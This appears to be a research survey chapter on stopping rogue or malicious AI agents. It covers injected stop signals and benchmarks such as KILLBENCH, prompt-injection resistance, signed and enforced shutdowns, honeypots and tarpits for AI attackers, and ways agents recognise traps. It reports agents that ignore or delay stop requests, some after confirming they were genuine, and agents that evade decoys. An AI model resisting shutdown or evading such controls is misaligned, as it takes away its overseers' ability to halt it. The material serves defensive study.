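AISI's record shows that a skilled team can break any current model if it has enough time, but an emergency may not allow enough. Suppose the chance of finding a working attack is the same in every minute of searching. A defender with one hour then has a better than 99% chance of success if the search takes ten minutes on average, but only a 13% chance if it takes seven hours on average.

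A developer with a copy of the model could search for attacks in advance, but would have to repeat the search for every new model. Stored attacks can quickly become useless, as the human competitors' attacks did against GPT-5.6. A trained attacker that writes new ones may stay useful longer. Yin and colleagues trained theirs further against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, where its success rate within ten tries reached 82.3%. The rate was still 73.9% against version 1.3, which Meta had said was more resistant to such attacks. A developer would therefore do better to maintain an attacker, and retrain it whenever the model changed, than to save a single prompt.

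That option is weaker against an agent from an unknown developer. Yin and colleagues needed a series of intermediate targets and many test attacks on each, while a defender might get only a few attempts at an unfamiliar agent. Their attacker's success rate within ten tries ranged from 21.8% to 95.4% across models it had never trained against, which gives some idea of how uncertain the outcome would be.

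Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defence can succeed without being perfect, because criminals will give up once an attack costs more than it is worth. A government trying to stop a dangerous agent would spend almost any amount, so higher costs alone would not protect the agent. But spending more might not help the government if the agent moved too fast or resisted attacks as well as GPT-5.6-Terra, against which all ten attempts failed in 55% of the test cases.

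## Stopping an agent with text it reads

A defender could try to halt an agent by triggering the refusals that developers train into language models. *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent* (Lee and Park, 2025) proposes doing this with text on a web page that makes a visiting agent treat its own task as harmful or unauthorised. The page's code hides the text from human visitors, but an agent that extracts the page's contents still reads it.

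Lee and Park wrote their signals with a program called AutoGuard. One language model drafted a signal, an agent with a harmful task visited a page containing it, and another model judged whether the agent had refused. After two failures, the first model revised its draft. In 89% of trials, the finished signal stopped a GPT-4o agent that was collecting personal data. A simple injected command stopped it in 1% of trials, and a legal warning in 6%.

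GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both wrote effective signals, but DeepSeek-R1's never worked. A signal is only text with a single purpose, so it is a very narrow weapon, but in these tests it took a capable general model to write an effective one.

### How KILLBENCH works

For the revised paper, *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee and colleagues built a much larger test called KILLBENCH, with 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios. Three of the scenarios are collecting personal data, writing divisive content and scanning websites for security flaws. The other five cover bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation. A separate set of 250 legitimate tasks tests how the signals affect harmless agents.

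The researchers tested four types of agent: an ordinary one, one that also processes images, one instructed in advance to ignore stop signals, and one whose model had its safety training removed. The first three types each ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The last ran only on an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.5.

They compared four signals:

- The learned signal came from a new version of AutoGuard, which tried many candidate texts on a panel of language models and increasingly favoured the ones that worked.
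- The direct command imitated a message from the agent's own platform ordering it to stop.
- The legal warning cited computer-misuse laws and said that automated visitors had no permission to use the site.
- The gradient-optimised text was a meaningless-looking string, calculated from the weights of a small Llama model to make that model refuse.

The researchers used one fixed wording of each signal for every agent and task, and always put the signal on the second page the agent visited. Because delivery didn't vary, KILLBENCH measures only whether agents comply.

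A lasting refusal counted as a halt only if it began when the signal appeared or one step later. Refusals that began later went into a separate category. A language model identified the refusals, and its labels closely matched a person's on a sample of 100 steps.

Some agents refuse a harmful task before they reach the signal, and the signal should get no credit for those. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a conditional halt rate. If *H* is the share of all runs that the signal halted and *R* is the share in which the agent had already refused, then

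conditional halt rate = *H* / (1 − *R*).

The ordinary GPT-5.2 agent refused 24.2% of the harmful tasks on its own, and the learned signal halted 62.8% of all runs. Dividing 62.8% by the 75.8% of tasks that the ordinary agent did not refuse gives a conditional halt rate of about 83%.

### Which signals halted which agents

The table shows conditional halt rates, averaged over four models in the first three rows and over all 13 combinations of model and agent type in the bottom row.

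| Type of agent | Learned signal | Direct command | Legal warning | Gradient-optimised text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 56.8% | 62.9% | 29.6% | 4.6% |
| Also processes images | 70.0% | 70.7% | 36.7% | 3.9% |
| Told to ignore stop signals | 16.4% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| No safety training | 39.5% | 36.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| All combinations | 47.1% | 46.3% | 22.6% | 3.7% |

The highest success rate was 98.1%, for the learned signal against the image-processing agent running on Grok-4.3. At that rate, the signal would fail about once in 53 uses.

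The halting rate depended heavily on the agent's model. Averaged over the first three types of agent, the direct command halted GPT-5.2 in 69.6% of runs and Gemma 4 in 12.7%. The learned signal halted them in 64.2% and 16.4% of runs, respectively. A website owner who can't identify a visiting agent's model would not know which rate to expect.

Instructing agents to ignore stop signals cut the direct command's average halt rate from 62.9% to 7.7% and the learned signal's from 56.8% to 16.4%. The learned signal still halted Grok-4.3 about a third of the time but almost never halted Gemma 4. Anyone who deploys a harmful agent could easily add such an instruction, and a rogue agent that expected stop signals might decide on its own to ignore them.

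The result for the model without safety training is more encouraging for defenders. The learned signal and the direct command each halted the agent more than a third of the time, while the legal warning had almost no effect. If the signals worked only by triggering trained refusals, none of them should have had much effect on this model. The learned signal and the direct command probably work partly as ordinary prompt injections, which the model obeys because they look like instructions. If so, a defender might be able to halt an agent that has no objection to causing harm, although the evidence comes from one model.

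The gradient-optimised text failed even though Lee and colleagues had access to the internals of the Llama model they used to optimise it. To find out why, they tested the text on that same model, in the same position as during optimisation. It halted 14% of runs on new prompts from the scenarios it was designed for. The rate fell to 2.4% with a different set of scenarios and to 3% with a different model.

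A developer that still held an escaped agent's weights could calculate the text for the right model. But it would also need to know what text would surround the signal, and each agent's software converts web pages into text differently. Signals whose meaning the agent can understand are less sensitive to these details, though still affected by them. In Lee and Park's earlier tests, moving the signal from the start of a page's script to the end cut its success rate against agents scanning for security flaws from 83% to 60%.

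KILLBENCH also favors the defender because the signal always reaches the agent in its tests. Even when a signal works, it ends only one run of one agent, and the person running that agent can start it again.

### What happens to legitimate agents

The signals were much less impressive on legitimate tasks, which Lee and colleagues tested only with GPT-5.2. The agents completed 78.7% of these tasks without a signal, 22.0% with the learned signal, and 0.8% with the direct command.

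Suppose that 10,000 agents running on GPT-5.2 visit a website, and 1% of them are harmful. The learned signal halted about 50% of GPT-5.2's harmful runs, averaged over the three types of agent. This is lower than the conditional rate because it counts every run, including those in which the agent had already refused. The signal would therefore halt about 50 of the 100 harmful agents. About 24 others would have refused anyway, and most of the rest would carry on.

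The other 9,900 agents would normally complete 78.7% of their tasks. The signal lowers this rate by 56.7 percentage points, which would prevent about 5,600 legitimate tasks from being completed, or about 112 for each harmful agent halted. The direct command would halt about 53 harmful agents and prevent about 7,700 legitimate tasks from being completed.

This is only partly because harmful agents are rare. If half of the 10,000 visitors were harmful, the learned signal would halt about 2,500 of them, but about 2,800 legitimate tasks would still be lost. The signal hardly distinguishes between harmful and harmless agents because its text applies to any task.

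A signal that described one kind of wrongdoing, such as collecting personal data without permission, might let a shopping agent continue. This was closer to Lee and Park's original idea. But the defender would have to know in advance what harmful agents were likely to do. A harmful agent also might not recognise that the description applied to it if its user had given it an innocent-sounding reason for its task.

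Selectivity matters less in places where no legitimate agent should be. A company could put a stop signal in a private folder or on an internal server that its own agents never use, so anything that read it would already be suspicious. Defenders place decoys in such locations for the same reason. During an emergency, a company might also accept losing all its automated work for an hour. Neither exception applies to a public web page that ordinary agents visit all day.

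### Resistance to hijacking is resistance to stopping

A stop signal from a third party is a prompt injection, even if its purpose is good. Developers are trying to make agents ignore instructions in web pages, files and emails, and an agent that learned to do so would also ignore stop signals placed there.

Lee and Park tested their stop signal on ChatGPT agent, a commercial product with defences against prompt injection. They gave the agent openly harmful requests, which should have been the easiest to stop. The signal halted four of ten attempts to collect personal data, two of ten attempts to write divisive replies and one of ten attempts to scan for security flaws. Sometimes the agent paused, apparently treating the signal as an attack, and asked its user whether to continue, so the person who had set the harmful task could tell it to go on.

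A filter could remove a website's stop signal before the agent sees it. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a defence in which a separate language model checks incoming text and deletes any injected instructions. Such a filter would probably delete the stop signal too.

Newer models also seem to be getting better at resisting planted orders. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes simulations where injected text told agents to shut down a crew's life support. GPT-6 almost never obeyed. Grok 4.7 obeyed less often than its predecessor when the order came through less trusted channels, but it obeyed every time the order seemed to come from a trusted source. These orders were to shut down equipment, not the agent itself. But the highest halt rates in KILLBENCH came from two older models, Grok-4.3 and GPT-5.2, so the same signals may work less well on newer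 ones.

Agents are unlikely to ignore all outside text, because many ordinary tasks require following some of the instructions in it. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, gives the example of a website that asks for a confirmation code sent to the user's inbox. Defenders will therefore probably still be able to influence agents through text, but they will have to make a stop signal look like something the agent has reason to obey.

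### Agents that stop for anyone

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence of the conflict. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, added a request to stop and observed what a model did next. In one set of tests, the request was genuine but arrived as plain text, with no way to check who had sent it. In another, the researchers planted a request in a file or database result that the agent read during its task. In that second set, a good agent should carry on, because anybody could have put the text there.

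The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. It also includes a version in which the agent could check the genuine request's digital signature.

| Model | Did not stop for a genuine request, no signature check | Did not stop for a genuine request, signature check available | Stopped for a planted request, no signature check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
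| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |

Without a signature check, most models were either easy or hard to stop, whether the request was genuine or planted. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed genuine requests, but it also obeyed most of the planted ones. Fable 5 ignored 31 of the 32 planted requests and nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was an exception and did fairly well on both measures.

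The planted requests are the relevant test for a website owner dealing with a stranger's agent. Such a request would often stop Gemini 3.1 Pro but almost never stop Fable 5. If Fable 5 escaped, its resistance to hijacking would make it hard for outsiders to stop it this way.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) shows that making an agent more willing to stop can also make it easier for attackers to stop it. Xiao planted false warnings in documents and messages so that agents would abandon legitimate work. In 9.8% of 51 cases, Gemini 3 Flash under ordinary instructions completed the task without a false warning but failed it with one. When Xiao instructed the model to put caution first, the figure rose to 86.3%. The model still completed 96% of the tasks that contained no warning, so a developer who tested only ordinary tasks would not have noticed the problem.

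Xiao found that asking agents to check a warning against a trusted record before acting on it partly solved the problem. On a smaller set of 15 document tasks, this raised Gemini's completion rate after a false warning from 13% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. But Xiao had labelled the trustworthy sources in advance. An agent in real use would have to identify them itself or rely on a system that did.

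When Xiao changed the trusted record as well, the agents stopped in at least 93% of cases. This might help a company when a stranger's agent has entered its systems, because the company controls its own records. It could mark a transaction as cancelled or a file as restricted, instead of just posting a notice. But Xiao's agents were trying to follow the rules, and a rogue agent might read the same record and carry on.

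### Stop signals that developers build in

A signal that exploits a weakness stops working when the developer fixes the weakness. A developer could instead build in a signal that the agent is supposed to obey, and keep it working from one model to the next.

For some time, outsiders could do something close to this to Claude with a string meant for testing. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide for developers, *Handle streaming refusals*, included the string, which made the company's system return a refusal so that developers could test how their software handled one. *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* (Frichette) explains that the string also worked when somebody else put it in a document or tool result that Claude read. If the string stayed in the conversation history, every later request failed too, until the software removed it.

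The string had an advantage over the stop signals in KILLBENCH because it worked without persuading the agent of anything. But it was just as unselective, stopping legitimate Claude agents as readily as harmful ones. Olejnik pointed out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that it could disable an agent meant to audit another system. The auditor would stop before using any of its tools, and the record might look like a normal completion.

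Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled this behaviour by May 2026, and the current version of the guide no longer lists the string. Anthropic now advises developers to send refused requests automatically to another Claude model, so even if someone finds a new way to cause a refusal, it may no longer halt an agent. The string also would not have stopped an escaped copy of Claude running on other people's computers, because the copy would not send its requests through Anthropic's system.

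A built-in signal could instead be an open convention. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard notice that a server can show an agent to ask it to leave or to stop what it is doing. The notice is modeled on robots.txt, a file that websites use to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and the paper cites an index of 30 agents in which the developers of only six said their crawlers respect it.

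The notice worked fairly well when models saw it on connecting to a server. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. It was less reliable once an agent had started work. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. When the notice appeared in the output of a command, they did not mention it. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time, but finished the task and reported the request afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the same notice in the command output. These are old models, but Biyani and colleagues found newer models that also kept working after being told to stop. For example, when Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was running out, it decided to "quickly apply the fix" first.

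### Signatures and enforced stops

Digital signatures help protect against impostors. The agent's operator signs a stop request with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the request is genuine. In Biyani and colleagues' main experiment, the agent's instructions identified the trusted operator, and the agent could ask the surrounding software to check a signature before deciding what to do. Across 63,000 tests in three settings, the models failed to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases.

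On Terminal-Bench 2, the change cut Fable 5's failures from 23% to zero and Qwen's from 47.5% to 11.7%. A developer can therefore make an agent much more willing to stop for its operator without making it stop for everyone. But a signature only identifies the sender. In the tests based on real programming sessions, about 61% of the failures happened after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. The agents' most common explanation in those tests was that the task took priority.

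The tests also covered only agents pursuing goals that someone had given them. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent with harmful goals of its own might resist more strongly, or stop its operator from sending the request.

In Munirathinam's last experiment, the agent had no choice about stopping. A program monitored everything the agent's tools returned and ended the run as soon as it detected the stop notice. This worked in all 120 trials with six models, whereas the same models stopped voluntarily in only 28 of 120. The perfect score is unsurprising because the program only had to recognise a fixed piece of text, but the difference shows how much reliability a defender loses by asking the agent to cooperate.

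Even an enforced stop can leave a command running. In a test described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), pressing the interrupt key during a 30-second command immediately produced a message that the run had been aborted, but the command ran to completion in all three trials. To halt an agent completely, its software must also stop any commands and helper programs still running and cancel queued requests.

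Lawmakers have started to require some means of stopping AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 laws and other governance documents and finds such binding requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again. Perez argues that coordination is especially hard with agents, because several companies may control different parts of one system and a stop in one place may leave it running elsewhere.

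Signatures and enforced stops mainly help the people who run the agent. A website owner does not have the operator's secret key, and a criminal who operates an agent can choose whose signatures it trusts or remove the program that enforces stops. Developers could give a public authority a key that all their agents recognise, but anyone who stole that key could shut down legitimate agents everywhere. An agent that had escaped and set up its own software could leave out both protections. Outsiders would then have to rely on planting text that the agent might not read or obey.

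## Trapping an agent among decoys

A decoy can work even on an agent that ignores stop signals. If the agent believes the decoy is real, it keeps running but spends its effort on something worthless. Security teams have long used decoys against human intruders. A honeypot is a fake or deliberately weak system with no legitimate users, so anyone who touches it is suspect. A honeytoken is a fake password or key that exposes whoever uses it, and a tarpit is a service that keeps an intruder busy for as long as possible. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentSnare* that website operators also trap misbehaving crawlers in automatically generated mazes of links. WebCloak's scrambled pages likewise make crawlers waste effort.

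### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a program that runs decoys alongside a machine's real services. The decoys include a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a login page with an obvious database flaw. When a visitor exploits a decoy, Mantis treats this as an attack and adds an instruction, hidden from human visitors, to the decoy's reply.

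This is a prompt injection that leaves the agent's goal in place and presents the next step as the way to finish the break-in. The researchers found this more effective than telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

Mantis can then send the agent into a tarpit, a fake file system that creates new folders with tempting names whenever the agent opens one. Alternatively, it can get the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the computer the agent is running on.

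The researchers tested Mantis on three practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. All three had flaws that were very easy to exploit, which made them harder to defend because an agent could find the real way in within a few steps. Three attack programs, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had up to 30 rounds per attack, and the researchers ran each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the programs succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs. With it, they succeeded in less than 3%, and Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95%.

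No agent in the tarpit tried to turn back. However, Mantis only had to hold an agent until the 30-round limit, so the experiment does not show that it could hold one indefinitely. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Most of Mantis's failures occurred because the agent botched its attack on the decoy and moved on to the real service before it received the hidden instruction.

### Newer models and fixed decoys

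*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes a wider set of defences, which disguise valuable data, plant honeytokens meant for language models, and set traps such as loops that exploit a model's limited memory. The defences protected all eleven practice machines in the paper's tests, and most did not need prompt injection, according to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026).

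Wang, Zhao and colleagues later tested 13 decoys and injections of the kinds used in these two studies against newer models. Each model attacked 15 web applications with known flaws, with three attempts at each application and up to 200 tool calls (actions such as sending a request or running a command) per attempt. The table shows how many applications each model broke into at least once.

| Attacking model | No defence | Fixed decoys | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
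|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 29 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

The fixed decoys made no difference. The agents ignored six of the 13 because they were unrelated to what the agent was trying at the time. They dropped another five after one or two checks. The last two failed because the agent had already found a real way in.

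Cowrie is a widely used honeypot that imitates a command line, and HoneyLLMd uses a language model to write its replies. AgentSnare, the researchers' own system, plants hints that lead to a fake maintenance login. Once an agent enters, a small language model generates fake files, passwords and records to match what the agent looks for. Other software tracks them so that later replies stay consistent.

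The model that invents the decoys has 4 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it for this one job. In a separate test with another attacker, the system prevented every break-in. When GPT-6 Luna, a more capable general model, invented the decoys instead, the attacker broke into one of the 15 applications. The difference is slight, but it suggests that a small specialised model can do this part of the defence at least as well as a larger general one.

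AgentSnare left the real applications reachable and absorbed about half of the agents' tool calls. An agent with twice the budget might therefore call the real application about as often as an agent with the original budget would if there were no decoys. But the decoys also misled agents about whether they had succeeded. Of 724 claims to have finished the task, 648 relied on fake evidence. An agent that believes it has finished may stop attacking, at least until it finds that a password it stole doesn't work.

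Adapting a decoy to the agent does not always help this much. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed an adaptive decoy next to a web page with a real flaw. Agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs without the decoy and 38 of 48 with it.

### Sending the intruder to a copy

Decoys are weakest when the agent can choose between them and a real flaw. In both runs with decoys in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small model ignored every decoy, read a real key that the server had leaked, and copied the protected records.

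Ghifiardi then tested a different small model against three versions of the server, 20 times each. The model stole the records in every run with the leak open and in none with it closed. Replacing the leaked key with a honeytoken also stopped every theft, so the decoy prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did. But the decoy also identified the attacker in 19 of its 20 runs, and the server then blocked the attacker automatically.

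A defender who knows about a flaw should therefore fix it. Decoys are more useful against flaws that nobody has found yet. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, built a defence against such flaws. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads an application's source code, predicts where attackers will strike, and plans fake pages and honeytokens. During an attack, the defender uses no language model. A fixed program watches for visitors who use a honeytoken, open a fake page or attack one of the predicted weak points, and sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

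An agent running on Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications without this defence and five with it. The researchers had designed the defence using the same model and applications, so they also tested it against ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX broke into 20 of the 40 applications without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, its successes fell from 15 to zero.

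ARTEX's attacks worked on 12 of the 20 new applications, but it broke into the copy instead of the real application. Sending flagged visitors to a copy contains them more strongly than AgentSnare does, because they can no longer reach the real application, even with a working attack. However, requests that arrive before the program flags a visitor still reach the real application. ARTEX typically sent five or six of these, but an agent that guessed the right attack immediately could break in before being flagged.

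Roh and colleagues did not test whether blocking flagged visitors would have worked as well. Blocking would be simpler, but the attacker would learn that the defender had noticed.

### Agents that look for traps

The strongest evidence that agents can learn to recognise decoys comes from Cordeiro and colleagues, who tested an attack program called Rouxii with three open models. Rouxii identified 19% of honeypots with ordinary instructions, and 97% when the instructions also listed the known signs of common honeypots and explained how to interpret them. It mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

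The same clues were present in both cases, but the models seldom interpreted them as signs of deception without help. An attacker can therefore learn to spot a familiar honeypot from a paragraph of text, without retraining. Recognition can also put the honeypot at risk. Cordeiro and colleagues found ways to disable one honeypot while its monitoring still showed it as running, and to make another give false information.

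These were standard honeypots whose flaws security researchers had already documented. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran Rouxii on GPT-5.4 against AgentSnare, which has no fixed signs of this kind. Rouxii broke into none of the 15 applications, compared with three when they were undefended. It still used about 40% of its tool calls on the decoy, but a smaller share of its claimed successes relied on fake evidence (78%, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4 without Rouxii). Because Rouxii had broken into only three of the undefended applications, this is weak evidence that AgentSnare can stop an attacker that expects deception.

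An agent that recognises one trap can still fall for another. In five of its reports, ARTEX called one item a decoy but presented another planted secret as real. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with decisions by 47 human security testers. It concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than it works on people.

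### What a trap costs each side

Decoys can require little money or computing power. Roh and colleagues spent about $2 and 7 to 16 minutes planning the defence of each application, and their fixed program then needed no further model calls. AgentSnare's small model uses about 8 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card. Using a leading commercial model instead would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per trapped agent.

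The attacker pays for the model's work at every step. Mantis can raise this cost by returning thousands of folder names at once, all of which the model must read. The increase depends on the agent's design. In Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese's tests, an agent that kept repeating recent results to its model cost much more to run than one that summarised them or cut them short.

Checking for a trap can save the attacker most of this cost. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini faced eight honeypots and 12 real machines. Without a check, it wasted an average of 50 cents on each honeypot it entered, but with a check it moved on to another machine after spending about 4 cents.

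The check first looked for a command line that behaved strangely, then tested whether the machine could send data out. Defenders often block outgoing traffic from honeypots so that intruders cannot use them to attack others, and the check identified these honeypots by that block. But Xie and colleagues had set up every real machine to allow outgoing traffic. If a defender blocked it on real machines too, such an agent might mistake them for honeypots and abandon them.

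An agent with many copies can save even more steps by sharing what it learns. If an agent has a 5% chance of recognising a trap at each step, it wastes 20 steps on average. A hundred copies that each fall into the trap separately would waste about 2,000 steps. If the first copy to escape describes the trap to the others, and each of them then needs one step to check for it, the total falls to about 119.

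Sharing information about decoys helps less if each decoy looks different, as AgentSnare's decoys can. A copy of the real application may also contain few clues that it is a decoy, but in seven of Roh and colleagues' runs, an agent that had broken into the copy could see names that distinguished it from the original.

A rogue agent on stolen computers would not pay for the wasted steps, but it would still lose time and computing power. In the earlier model of divided resources, that loss leaves it fewer resources for its aims and its defence.

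### Delay and confinement

Unlike a sandbox, a decoy cannot hold an agent that recognizes it, because the agent usually runs on a computer outside the defender's control. The defender controls only the decoy's replies, so an agent that grows suspicious can close the connection and attack a different network.

An agent can also come back under a new identity. Roh and colleagues' program keeps a record of each visitor, but a returning agent with a new identity would start with a clean record. Their experiments did not test this. In one of Ghifiardi's tests with a team of agents, the server blocked three of five attackers within a minute of offering them the bait, while the other two kept their access. Trapping or blocking one agent therefore does not necessarily slow the others.

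The one partial exception is an agent that installs a copy of itself on an isolated decoy machine. The isolation would contain the copy even if it recognised the trap, but the original would remain free.

Delay still helps if the defender uses the time to fix the flaw, change passwords or warn other networks. Some responses need very little time. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, the server refused an intruder's valid key within about 0.3 seconds of a login to a honeypot, and a legitimate user still completed all 100 requests.

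A decoy can also reveal what kind of agent has arrived. In 2024, Reworr and Volkov put a honeypot on the open internet with planted instructions that led AI agents to reveal themselves. Models have since become better at resisting such instructions, so *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) uses decoys that require the agent to supply information to proceed. For example, a fake server might require a written record of a change before it releases a password. The researchers used the agent's answers to identify which of 15 models it was running on, and they were right about 90% of the time. The agents' writing still contained useful clues when the researchers told them to hide their identity.

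A defender who had prepared separate attacks for several models could use a decoy to identify the target's model and choose which attack to try. The decoy would not identify a rogue agent running on an unfamiliar model, and an agent that had changed its own weights might no longer write like the original model.

### Striking back

Mantis's counterattack could reach the computer where the agent is running. A defender with control of that machine could stop the agent, whereas the tarpit only delays it.

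Trapping an agent among decoys has become harder with newer models, although the evidence comes from a different kind of counterattack. AgentTrap tries to make an agent reveal the secret key it uses to access its language model. A defender with that key could ask the model's provider to cut the agent off. AgentTrap obtained the key in only 9 of 48 runs, all with two of the eight attack programs. It never worked on agents running Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5, which recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key. Another program, Strix, was safe because its tools ran in a sandbox that could not reach the key. An escaped agent running its own copy of a model might have no key to steal.

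The law is a further obstacle, because laws against unauthorised access to computers generally do not exempt victims who break into an attacker's machine. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese acknowledged the legal and ethical problems and limited their tests to controlled environments. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues describe such methods as "not generally applicable" because they can count as hacking back.

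The machine may also belong to somebody else. Intruders often attack through computers they have already broken into, and a rogue agent might be running on a hospital's server or in a company's cloud account. Taking over or shutting down that machine could harm people who had nothing to do with the attack.

An agent that uses a honeytoken may not be an attacker. Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent the correct key for its work, but the agent found the honeytoken, used that instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi's server blocks visitors for only 15 minutes, so the mistake was easy to undo. If the server had counterattacked automatically, it would have broken into a legitimate user's computer.

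## Whether specialised tools or general models are better at hacking

A defender who broke into the machine running an agent could shut the agent down, even if it ignored stop signals and recognised every decoy. But a capable agent could also break into the defender's machines. The outcome of a fight between AI systems might therefore depend largely on hacking. Researchers can also use hacking to test LeCun's claim that specialised machines always beat general ones.

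### Who benefits from needing only one hole

According to an old rule of computer security, an attacker has to find only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. This seems to favour LeCun's specialist, because a general agent runs on ordinary software, and any flaw in that software could let the specialist in.

However, the agent may also be attacking. When it tries to break into a bank or a developer's servers, it needs to find only one hole that the people running them failed to close. Whichever side attacks has this advantage, so it doesn't show that the specialist would win overall.

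The agent may even benefit more, because it has a wider choice of targets. If it wants computing power, it can break into any poorly protected machine, whereas the specialist has to get into the particular machines the agent is using. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that in the July attack on Hugging Face, the AI found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's network.

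### The defender's advantages

Defenders usually know their own systems better than an intruder does. They can also fix flaws, and they can start looking for them before anyone attacks. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and limited access to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

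A flaw still has to be fixed after it is found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported at the time of the announcement that developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found.

A fix can also help attackers, because the changed code shows them where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model started from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It built working exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw, for six releases of the browser.

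A rogue agent would have some of the advantages that other defenders have. If it had chosen its own software, it could search that software for flaws and fix them without waiting for anyone's approval. On a stolen computer, though, it might know less about the machine than the owner does.

People trying to stop the agent would also have to decide whether to disclose flaws in widely used software. Such a flaw might let the specialist reach the agent, but only until the agent's machines were patched. Keeping the flaw secret would leave everyone else exposed to the agent, while publishing a fix would protect them but also let the agent patch its own machines.

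### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. In one of their examples, a country can afford to wall off only half its border, so an invader can go around the wall. If both countries double their spending, the defender can finish the wall and close that route.

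They find a similar pattern in the search for zero-days, flaws that the software's developers do not know about. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them on average and the defender finds *D*, and the two searches are independent. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the average number left for the attacker to use is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The table applies this to a system with ten flaws when both sides put in the same effort. The last column gives the chance that the attacker knows at least one flaw the defender has missed, assuming each side finds exactly the number shown.

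| Flaws each side finds | Average number left for the attacker | Chance of at least one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

As both sides search harder, the average number of flaws the attacker can use rises until each side has found half of all the flaws, then falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. But if the attacker needs only one flaw, it keeps most of its advantage until both sides have found nearly all of them. Even when the defender has fixed nine out of ten flaws, an attacker who has searched equally hard has a 90% chance of knowing the tenth.

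The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if they used similar AI tools. In the extreme case, both run the same model and it always finds the same eight flaws, so a defender who searches first and fixes all eight leaves the attacker none to find. Such overlap makes a head start such as Project Glasswing more valuable than it appears from the table.

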